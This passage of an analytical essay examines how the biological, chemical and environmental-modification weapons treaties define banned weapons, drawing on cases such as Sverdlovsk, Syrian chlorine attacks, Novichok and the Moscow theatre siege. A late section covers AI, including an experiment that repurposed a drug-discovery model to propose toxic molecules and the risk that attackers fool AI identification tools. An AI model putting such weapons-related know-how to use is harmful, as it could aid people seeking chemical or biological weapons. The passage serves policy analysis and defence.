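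Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, want to change the definition to close two gaps they see: microbes engineered to destroy materials, and cyberattacks that make laboratory equipment produce something harmful. They seem to be wrong that the text leaves out such microbes, though they are right that most discussion has been about disease. Article I does not require an agent to harm a living thing, so a microbe bred to eat an enemy's fuel is still a microbial agent with no peaceful justification. Cyberattacks are a better example of a gap. A state that hacked a DNA synthesiser to make a pathogen would be producing a banned agent, but the malicious code alone would be hard to describe as an agent or a means of delivering one.

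Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, also includes AI and damage to materiel among current threats and calls for measures that cover the full range. These measures do not require a new definition. An amendment could do harm by suggesting that the original wording never covered the new threats.

### The Soviet programme

The convention does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects another of a breach can consult it under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, but any permanent member, including the United States and Russia, can veto an investigation.

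Once the convention was in force, Britain and the United States nevertheless thought they could spend much less on biological defence. Pearson (2004), in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions*, describes how the British defence ministry handed its microbiological research centre to the public health service and kept about 12 scientists, who worked mainly on how to decontaminate a Scottish island used for anthrax trials in the Second World War.

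The Soviet Union expanded its programme instead. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did real medical work and also developed weapons. The programme, which also included military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had 20,000-litre fermenters that could have produced enormous quantities of anthrax in wartime.

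The first review conference, in March 1980, declared Article I "sufficiently comprehensive". On its last day, the American delegate Charles Flowerree announced that his government had asked Moscow about an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The question was whether a lethal agent had been present "in quantities inconsistent with the provisions of the Convention". The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, replied that people had eaten infected meat, which was believable because people do catch anthrax from livestock.

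Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it and ordered an end to it. Russia let American and British experts visit some of Biopreparat's sites in 1993 and early 1994, but never let them visit the military sites. In November 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory on one day in April 1979.

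The wording of Article I did not cause this failure. The Soviet government denied having a programme and never argued that the convention allowed one. Other governments had no right to carry out inspections.

### The American biodefence projects

In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects:

- **Clear Vision:** The CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, without filling them with live agents, to learn how well the design worked.
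- **Bacchus:** A Pentagon agency put together a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and made a harmless substitute for anthrax. It wanted to know whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed.
- **Jefferson:** The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to find out whether it could defeat the American vaccine.

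The Bush administration said all three were defensive and therefore legal. This is a reasonable reading of Article I for Bacchus and Jefferson. The Nevada plant made no dangerous agent, and testing a vaccine is a protective purpose that can justify a small amount of even an alarming strain.

The legality of Clear Vision is more doubtful because the project came under the delivery clause, which does not exempt protective work. Critics argued that a germ bomb is designed for hostile use, whatever the builder means to learn from it. The government could answer that its engineers had designed these copies for testing, not for attack. That answer fits the words "designed to use", but any country caught with a few prototype bombs could say the same. The critics have the better argument from the text, since the drafters wrote a protective exception into one clause and left it out of the next.

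The United States had not declared the projects in the annual reports that the parties began exchanging in the 1980s to build confidence. If American satellites had found a similar factory or bomblet test in Iraq, U.S. officials would probably not have accepted that it was defensive.

### The failure of the verification protocol

By then the parties had spent ten years trying to add inspections. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible methods. A special conference in September 1994 set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol (Dando and Whitby, 2025), and by spring 2001 its chair had produced a complete compromise text. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive visits to them, and accept investigations of suspected breaches.

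In July 2001 the United States rejected the text. American officials argued that the inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching a determined cheat. Pearson, who had directed Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, wrote that the decision came "at the eleventh hour" and put the convention in crisis. The newspaper report on the three projects appeared six weeks later, and some critics suspected that the administration had rejected the text to protect the projects.

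The American objection had some force. Almost all biology is dual-use, and Saunders (2021), in *Can the Biological Weapons Convention address new biothreats?*, writes that inspectors cannot verify it the way they verify nuclear or chemical work. A small weapons laboratory could have passed a visit under the protocol. But a factory on the scale of Stepnogorsk, the kind of violation that had actually occurred, would have been much harder to explain. The protocol might have made large programmes riskier to run even if it missed small ones.

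### What evidence of purpose would look like

If an inspector finds a fermenter growing anthrax bacteria, the culture could belong to a vaccine maker, a weapons maker or a scientist testing gas masks. The vaccine maker might filter out the bacteria and keep a protein they release. The weapons maker would want the spores as a powder fine enough to inhale, and the mask tester might want a little of that powder too. The inspector would therefore look at what is done with the culture after it leaves the fermenter and compare the amount with the stated use.

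UN inspectors did this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, under powers from the Security Council and not from the convention. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacterial cultures, in 1988. Iraq said that it was for hospital laboratories, which used less than 200 kilograms a year:

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years' supply

Iraq had so much growth medium that it would have spoiled long before hospitals could use it. Inspectors could infer its purpose from the quantity, which had no peaceful justification, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons. Inferring purpose from quantity works less well for a few grams of a dangerous strain.

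Bijl and colleagues propose a broader set of indicators for judging a laboratory without direct proof of intent. Inspectors would score its technical risks, management, negligence and openness, each from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). Unexplained stocks, missing safety plans, hidden procedures and refusal of an audit would count against it. The average score would put the laboratory in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could lead to a formal investigation. They hope governments would find the result easier to accept because it is a risk rating rather than a verdict.

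Averaging the scores can hide a violation. A laboratory with an unjustified stock of a dangerous agent might score 4 for technical risk but 1 on everything else, and its average of 1.75 would place it near the second-best tier. A well-run weapons programme might also have excellent safety procedures, while a poor university with careless record-keeping would look suspicious. The indicators are probably better at finding dangerous laboratories than illegal ones, which is useful but different from enforcing Article I.

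### The talks in 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group must adopt its conclusions by consensus, according to the mandate reproduced in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Also in 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and made the first formal complaint under Article VI. The Security Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. Western governments called the charge disinformation, and there was no standing body of inspectors whose findings could have settled the dispute. The confidence-building reports are a poor substitute, since Saunders found that fewer than half the parties submitted one in 2021.

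The working group's draft would create two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. It would not create inspections, but it would set up a further group to discuss verification. Governments still disagree about whether that group could consider legally binding measures. During the August 2026 session the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. The negotiators also discovered that past conferences had asked for certain reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years in English, while the texts in the other five official languages all specified every two years.

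Delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text at least provisionally by the end of that session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of it is binding until they agree on the whole text. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the draft goes to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, although it does not ban making or keeping biological weapons.

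## The Chemical Weapons Convention: purpose backed by lists and inspectors

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. Its central test is nearly the same general purpose criterion as in the Biological Weapons Convention. Unlike the older treaty, it also has lists of chemicals that countries must declare and a permanent body of inspectors to check the declarations. The inspectors belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states. A chemical that appears on none of the lists can still be a chemical weapon, and attackers have repeatedly used unlisted ones since 1997.

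### When a chemical counts as a weapon

Article II, in the OPCW's published text, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a purpose the convention permits and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Every toxic chemical is therefore a weapon by default, and its owner has to bring it within the exception. As under the Biological Weapons Convention, a permitted purpose is not enough on its own. A city waterworks can hold many tonnes of chlorine, but a laboratory that wanted a tonne of sarin would fail the quantity condition even if it really meant to use it to test gas masks.

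The convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its "chemical action on life processes". This includes tear gas, because temporary incapacitation is enough, but not explosives and incendiaries, which do their damage by blast and heat. The definition does not mention plants, so it did not settle the old argument about herbicides under the Geneva Protocol. The preamble only recognises that other agreements and international law prohibit herbicides in war.

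The convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four groups of purposes. The largest covers industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work. Countries may also use toxic chemicals to develop protection against them, and for military purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling rockets. The last group is law enforcement, which has caused most of the trouble.

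### What the schedules add

The lists are three schedules in an annex. According to a parenthesis in Article II, they identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures". The drafters sorted the chemicals by how dangerous they were and how much ordinary industry needed them.

| Category | Kind of chemical | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for a few narrow purposes |
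| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with some commercial use | BZ, an incapacitating agent, and several precursors | Plants declare yearly amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare yearly production above 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Many ordinary industrial products | Sites declare yearly production above 200 tonnes, or less for some types |

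Except for the one-tonne ceiling in Schedule 1, these numbers determine who must file declarations and receive inspectors, not what is legal. A plant that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics does not have to declare it, but a kilogram intended for artillery shells is a chemical weapon. A missile with a range just below 500 kilometres was lawful under the INF Treaty, whereas staying just below a threshold in this convention exempts a producer from declarations and routine inspections but not from the ban. The European Union's AI Act also pairs a general test with a number, though that test concerns what a model can do.

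The convention also covers unlisted chemicals, as the table shows, because the drafters worried that the lists alone would miss some factories that could make weapons agents. Many factories that make pesticides or medicines have suitable equipment, so the drafters let inspectors visit some of them even when they produce no listed chemicals.

Routine inspections are based on countries' declarations, but a country can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. This procedure is the best suited to enforcing the purpose test, because a government that makes an unlisted weapon will not declare it. However, no government used it in the convention's first 25 years. Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to an accusation, and an inspection that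 found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

The convention also requires each party to apply the ban to people and companies through its own criminal law. India's act (on the legal database Indian Kanoon) copies the purpose test almost word for word. The test's wording is very broad for a criminal statute, as the US Supreme Court found in 2014 in the case of Carol Anne Bond. Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread two unlisted toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the US law that implements the convention.

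The court overturned her conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover local crimes of this sort. He observed that on the government's reading, a parent who considered killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the statute's words plainly covered what Bond did. Scalia's reading of the text was the stronger one, but the case suggests that judges will narrow a neutral definition when taking it literally seems absurd.

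### Chlorine in Syria

German troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, which the Arms Control Association (2021) describes as the first known use of chemical weapons in modern history. Yet chlorine is on none of the Convention's schedules. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics, water treatment and many other uses, and declarations on that scale would overwhelm the inspectors. The rule for unlisted organic chemicals doesn't cover chlorine either, because it isn't a carbon compound.

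Syria joined the convention in autumn 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014. In April, while the removal was still under way, helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on opposition-held villages. The removal plan did not cover chlorine because Syria could lawfully keep it for its waterworks, but under the convention it became a chemical weapon once the air force intended it for a bomb.

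The public discussion was less clear than the treaty. President Obama said in May 2015 that chlorine had not historically been listed as a chemical weapon, though its use in this way could be prohibited. That is accurate, but it makes the ban sound like a special case when it is how Article II normally works. Syria and Russia mostly disputed the facts, denying that the Syrian government had carried out the attacks. They did not rely on chlorine's absence from the schedules.

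An OPCW mission concluded in September 2014 that someone had repeatedly used chlorine as a weapon in three villages, but it had no authority to say who. A joint OPCW-United Nations team later blamed the Syrian air force for three chlorine attacks, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. The OPCW's members then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to create their own investigation team, according to The Trench (2021). Russia and Iran called the team illegal. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders that killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018.

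Chlorine use is also harder to prove than nerve agent use. The gas disperses quickly, and many of the substances it leaves behind also come from household bleach. Sarin, a nerve agent, breaks down into products with few innocent explanations. In the chlorine cases, investigators relied heavily on dented cylinders, damage to buildings, witnesses and flight records.

The consequences for Syria were modest and late. In April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, and The Trench noted that support had grown since the 2018 vote. The OPCW restored the rights in July 2026, after President Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The search for Assad's remaining weapons depends partly on foreign money, and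 Koblentz (2026) warned in October, in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Novichok and the slow growth of the list

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed it in the Moscow press in September 1992, the month negotiators finished the text of the convention. They did not put Novichoks on the schedules. Western governments that learned more about the agents in the following years had a reason to keep quiet, because adding a chemical to a public list means identifying it, which shows everyone what to make. The American negotiators of the ABM Treaty had faced a milder version of this problem when they chose not to name lasers.

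Novichoks were still illegal from the day the convention came into force. Their only known use was as weapons, so no government could claim a permitted purpose for more than the small amounts needed for protective research. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility also covers such agents. It includes plants that made listed agents after 1945, and plants that made any other chemical suited to weapons if that chemical has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year.

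In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a British woman who came into contact with the poison months later, died. Britain accused Russia of breaching the convention. Russia denied responsibility and did not make the hopeless argument that the attack was lawful because the chemical was unlisted.

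The parties then updated the list. Ordinary amendments to the convention need a special conference, a majority of all the parties and no votes against, followed by ratification by every state that voted in favour. Technical changes to the annex on chemicals follow an easier route:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess it.
2. The Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend that the parties accept or reject it.
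3. If no party objects to the recommendation within a further 90 days, it stands. If one does, the annual Conference of the States Parties decides.
4. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two new families of nerve agents for Schedule 1 in October 2018, and the Council recommended them on 14 January 2019. Russia objected, so the matter went to the Conference. Russia had also made its own proposal, which the Council did not accept in its original form. On 27 November 2019, after Russia had revised its list, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The four new entries, the first additions to the schedules in the convention's history, took effect on 7 June 2020.

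The change took about 20 months from the first proposal, which is fast for a treaty with 193 parties, but it came nearly 28 years after Mirzayanov's article. Listing helped because countries now had to declare any stocks of these agents and could hold only small amounts. But the agents were already banned as weapons, and an attacker could still choose a slightly different one that was not listed.

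That happened within three months, in August 2020, when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW reported in October that laboratories had found a nerve agent in his blood and urine, similar in structure to the chemicals added in 2019 but not itself on any schedule. In 2021, 45 countries formally demanded an explanation from Russia. Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* recounts that their statements treated the poisoning as a use of chemical weapons even though the agent was unscheduled. Russia disputed the laboratory findings and replied with its own questions.

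Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. Two years later, five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. Epibatidine is also not on any schedule. Their statement, FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), called poisoning the "highly likely" cause of death and accused Russia of breaching the chemical and biological conventions, both of which cover toxins.

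In July 2026 the European Union imposed sanctions on six Russian scientists over the toxin epibatidine. *EU sanktionerer personer for udvikling af gift fundet i Navalnyjs krop* (B.T., 2026) reports that some of them had worked at the Signal research centre and published articles on how to produce the toxin, which the EU treated as developing a chemical weapon. Publication alone would be poor evidence of that, because chemists in many countries have studied epibatidine as a possible source of new painkillers. The EU's case is stronger because the scientists worked in the military field and the toxin was in the body of Alexei Navalny, who was in state custody.

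### The Moscow theatre and the law-enforcement exception

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre and took more than 800 people hostage. After three days Russian forces pumped a sedating aerosol through the building and then stormed it. According to a US State Department statement carried by Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 129 hostages died. The aerosol killed most of them. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, a medical opioid, and that the operation had used nothing the convention covered.

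The minister was wrong about the Convention's coverage, because a chemical that causes temporary incapacitation is a toxic chemical. Russia's real defence was the last permitted purpose, "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Article II defines a riot control agent as an unlisted chemical that rapidly produces irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends. BZ cannot qualify, because it is on Schedule 2. The Moscow aerosol was unlisted, but its effects did not disappear quickly. Its use was therefore lawful only if the law enforcement purpose also covers toxic chemicals that are not riot control agents.

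The word "including" suggests that the law enforcement exemption covers more than riot control. Lethal injection is the usual example of another use, and the countries that execute prisoners this way did not mean to give it up. Other provisions support a narrower reading. The convention makes each country declare which riot control agents it keeps but has no matching rule for other police chemicals, and it would be strange to require openness about tear gas while letting governments stock something much deadlier in secret. The condition that types and quantities be consistent with the permitted purpose also applies to law enforcement, and it is hard to argue that a chemical that kills more than a hundred hostages is consistent with rescuing them.

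Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist on chemical weapons, and Matthew Meselson, who investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, had warned in the mid-1990s, in a bulletin they edited, that the law-enforcement exception left a loophole for new incapacitating weapons. After the siege they wrote that few things could harm the long-term future of the chemical and biological conventions more than special exemptions for "non-lethal" chemicals.

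Their worry was well founded. A police programme and a military one can look identical because either would need a chemical, a way to disperse it, stocks and trained people. The convention also does not define law enforcement, so an army patrolling an occupied city could claim to be enforcing the law. A neighbour that saw such a programme might start its own as a precaution. The State Department has said that some countries hide offensive work behind the law enforcement exemption.

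Switzerland raised the subject formally in 2008, at the convention's second review conference, and Australia and the United States later joined the effort. The OPCW's scientific advisers supplied the technical argument in 2018, when they found that drugs such as fentanyl, which doctors can give safely under controlled conditions, have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because the dose varies across a room and people respond differently to the same dose. An attacker or rescuer who wants to make everyone unconscious quickly has to use enough to kill some of them.

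On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It states that aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's announcement (2021) lists 52 sponsoring countries. Eighty-five countries voted for it, 10 voted against, and 33 abstained. Russia voted against it (Law in Action, *Treating People Like Roaches*).

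Opponents complained mostly about procedure. Jakob reports that they argued the decision had no basis in the convention and was really an amendment, which the parties could make only by the slower route in Article XV. Some abstaining states accepted the substance but disliked the OPCW's move from consensus to voting. In *OPCW*, a summary of the meeting, Quinn quotes Pakistan's ambassador as saying that without consensus such decisions would yield only "politicization and hollow grandstanding". Iran and Russia formally disassociated themselves from the result.

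The condition on types and quantities makes it doubtful that the exception allowed these aerosols before 2021, and the decision expressly relied on that condition. The sponsors therefore had a reasonable case that they were spelling out what the text already required, not amending it. Their reading does not necessarily bind the countries that rejected it, because the 85 votes came from only 44 per cent of the OPCW's members and so were not an agreement among all the parties. South Korea's delegate, who supported the decision, said that it did not create any obligations.

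The 2021 result looks much like the General Assembly's divided vote on tear gas in 1969, but it is better evidence of what the treaty means. It came from the treaty's own conference, which has authority to decide questions about the treaty and needed a two-thirds majority of those voting. It is still weaker evidence than the consensus declarations on the Biological Weapons Convention. The State Department was too confident when it said that the vote "effectively ended the exemption".

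The decision is also quite specific, covering only chemicals that act on the central nervous system and only their use as aerosols. A government could try a drug that works in another way, or deliver one by dart. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the decision but warned against reading it as acceptance of other toxic chemicals as police weapons. Under the text, the understanding rests on the current state of science, and the OPCW's advisers are asked to keep reviewing it. A country that claimed to have found a safe aerosol could cite that sentence, although the problem of uneven doses, which the advisers raised, would be hard to solve.

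### How attention drifts to listed chemicals

The lists give inspectors definite items to count, and people tend to judge the convention by those counts. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile, almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, the Skripals were poisoned with a nerve agent. The OPCW's figure was correct, but it covered only the weapons Russia had chosen to declare. In 2026 the five governments that accused Russia over Navalny's death wrote that they were concerned it had not destroyed all of its chemical weapons.

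The OPCW's scientific advisers were cautious about Novichoks for a long time. In their 2012 report to the members, they mentioned the agents but said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed, although Mirzayanov had already published a book about them. Secrecy partly explains their caution. The advisers could not study the agents because governments would not discuss them, and governments that feared proliferation had no duty to discuss a chemical that was not on any schedule.

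Routine work also depends on lists. Customs officers, factory managers and national officials need a list to check shipments against, and few could apply a test of purpose to thousands of industrial chemicals. During industry inspections, the OPCW often limits its instruments to detecting scheduled chemicals to protect companies' trade secrets. This is a sensible compromise with industry, but the equipment may miss an unlisted agent in a sample.

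Without its lists of chemicals, called schedules, the convention would have had the same enforcement problem as the Biological Weapons Convention. Because the schedules specify what countries must declare, inspectors have been able to visit thousands of industrial sites and watch eight countries destroy their declared stocks. The United States finished last, in July 2023. The purpose test kept the ban from being limited to the listed chemicals.

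### Chemicals designed with AI

A group of 15 experts, convened under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, spent 2025 studying what artificial intelligence means for the convention. The OPCW published the group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. None of its 16 recommendations would change the definition of a chemical weapon. No change is needed, because a toxic molecule designed by a computer is still a toxic chemical. The group was more worried about threats that the existing schedules do not capture and about tools that reduce the skill and time needed to pursue them.

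Its best-known example is an experiment that Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022. They changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it selected for toxicity instead of avoiding it. The model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. The researchers did not make the molecules, and a poison is of little use as a weapon unless it is practical to produce, store and spread.

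Even so, the experiment makes it harder to rely on the schedules. The parties needed 20 months to add four entries. An entry can cover a whole family of related molecules, but a model can search outside the families that chemists already know. Publishing a list of the most dangerous predicted molecules would also help anyone who wanted to make them.

The group recommends that the OPCW use similar tools for defence. Staff would explore the molecules closest to known agents, estimate how toxic and how detectable they might be, and look for production routes that avoid listed ingredients. This would give inspectors some warning of possible new threats. The results would need close protection, for the same reason that governments once kept quiet about Novichoks.

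Automated laboratories raise a different problem. In a "cloud lab", a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots at the provider's site run the experiment. The OPCW's group cites a RAND study that identified 15 such organisations. A customer might design a molecule with AI and have it made without buying any ingredients or equipment, so investigators would learn less from the purchases they traditionally watch. A treaty that restricts chemicals according to their purpose also works less well when the provider possesses the chemical but only the customer knows what it is for.

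The group proposes gathering evidence of purpose earlier. It suggests that providers check who their customers are, screen requests for especially hazardous chemicals and keep records of jobs. It wants the OPCW to maintain a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools the public can use without any check. It also proposes a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as odd patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate context. Like the growth medium that revealed Iraq's biological programme, these signs can point to purpose, but they are weaker evidence because a university toxicologist might produce several of them during a normal week's work.

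AI may also help identify unlisted chemicals, which has been a weak point. Laboratories usually identify an unknown substance by comparing its spectrum, a kind of chemical fingerprint, with a library of known spectra. These libraries cover only a fraction of existing molecules, so a new agent may match nothing. Models can now predict the spectra of molecules that nobody has made, or infer a likely structure from a measured spectrum. But the group warns that an attacker who understood such a model could design a hazardous chemical that the model would classify as harmless. The group therefore wants the OPCW to test these systems with its partner laboratories before inspectors depend on them.

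## The Environmental Modification Convention: a ban triggered by the size of the effect

The Environmental Modification Convention, usually called ENMOD, forbids countries to attack each other by manipulating the environment, but only when the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Because this definition is effects-based, the same technique can be legal or illegal depending on the scale of its effects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, even a gram of a toxic chemical is a weapon if its owner means to use it as one. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* records that the UN General Assembly approved ENMOD's text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The convention now has 78 parties.

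### Rainmaking over Vietnam

In October 1966 the United States began an experiment over southern Laos in which aircraft seeded clouds with chemicals to increase rainfall. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman*, planners hoped to soften roads, set off landslides and wash out river crossings on North Vietnam's supply routes. Crews flew about 2,600 missions between 1967 and 1972. Nobody could establish how well the seeding worked, because nobody knew how much rain would have fallen without it.

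Senator Claiborne Pell wanted a treaty against such methods. The Senate adopted his resolution in July 1973, and its text is printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Weather Modification* (1974). The resolution included a draft treaty that banned any weather modification as a weapon of war, including attempts to change rain, hail, lightning or fog. The draft also covered climate, earthquakes and ocean currents, and it banned research aimed at such weapons. It set no minimum size for the effect, so it would have covered the rainmaking in Laos.

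In 1974, the Nixon administration considered three options: accepting no limits, banning techniques with long-term, widespread or especially severe effects, or banning all hostile uses. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, noted that only a few techniques, such as changing fog and rain, were working or nearly working. The second option would still allow most of these. In the U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, a Pentagon official said that the United States lacked the technology for most of what this option would ban. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, warned Nixon that critics might complain that the talks left out "the only things we know how to do and have done".

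Officials also had a more reasonable argument for the threshold, based on verification. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group*, one or a few aircraft could make rain unnoticed, while preparations for something much larger might be detectable. The threshold also suited the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who preferred no limits at all but thought this one would not seriously harm American forces.

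President Ford, Nixon's successor, approved the second option in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277*. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that covered burning vegetation and altering rivers. In August 1975 the two governments introduced identical new drafts containing the American threshold. Other countries tried and failed to remove the threshold during the negotiations and again at later conferences.

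### "Or" and "and"

Article I of ENMOD bans "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification techniques if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and are the means of harming another party. Article II defines these techniques as those that change the Earth (including its living things, rock, water and air) or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". An act therefore violates the convention only if it meets a test of purpose, a functional definition and a test of effect.

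The negotiating committee in Geneva agreed on meanings for the three adjectives in a set of "understandings", printed in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987). Six months after the General Assembly approved ENMOD, other negotiators finished Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which regulates conduct in war and uses very similar words to quite different effect.

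| | ENMOD (1976) | Additional Protocol I (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Widespread, long-lasting **or** severe effects | Widespread, long-term **and** severe damage |
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | No agreed figure |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | A decade or more, according to the drafting records |
| Severity | Serious or significant harm or disruption to human life, resources or other assets | No agreed definition |
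| Part played by the environment | A means of attack | The thing damaged, whatever the weapon |
| Damage that counts | Effects of deliberate modification | Damage that the attacker intended or should have expected |

A hostile flood that covered 1,000 square kilometres for three weeks could violate ENMOD but would be far too brief to violate the Protocol. Ordinary shelling that ruined a region for 20 years might violate the Protocol, but it would not violate ENMOD if the ruin was a side effect. The joint statement that began the American-Soviet talks in 1974 had referred to "widespread, long-lasting, and severe effects". ENMOD replaced "and" with "or", which made the ban much wider.

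The legal status of the understandings is a little unclear. The International Committee of the Red Cross's factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) describes them as not part of the convention. UNODA calls them an integral part of the convention but also says they are not incorporated into it. Under the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, they are part of the treaty's context if the parties accepted them as a related instrument, and otherwise only part of the negotiating record.

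Argentina's conduct supports giving the understandings the greater weight. In 1976 it told the committee that it could not accept the draft because it objected to Articles I and II and their understandings. When it joined the convention in 1987, it declared that it would interpret the disputed words according to those understandings. One could reply that Argentina would not have needed a declaration if the understandings already bound every party. But at the first review conference, in 1984, the Italian delegate had also said that the understandings had virtually become an integral part of the convention.

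### A valley on either side of the line

"Several hundred" is not an exact number. Suppose that it means 300. An air force seeds clouds over a valley 40 kilometres long, and the rain washes out some supply tracks. The ground dries within two weeks and the damage is too minor to count as severe, so only the area could make the operation illegal:

Rain over a strip 7 km wide: 40 km × 7 km = 280 km²

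Rain over a strip 8 km wide: 40 km × 8 km = 320 km²

By area alone, ENMOD allows the first operation and bans the second, even though the pilots may have done the same thing on a windier day. If "several hundred" means 500, both are legal. The convention also has no rule on whether to add the areas together if the air force seeds five valleys of 100 square kilometres each.

The understanding on Article II lists phenomena that environmental modification could cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in a region's ecological balance, and changes in weather patterns, climate patterns, ocean currents and the ozone layer. The committee agreed that hostile use of any of these would, or could reasonably be expected to, cause damage of the required size. "Weather patterns" includes precipitation, so a literal reader might conclude that even the smaller operation is illegal. An American statement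 printed in January 1977 (Ford Library, 1977) also describes hostile changes to weather patterns as prohibited outright.

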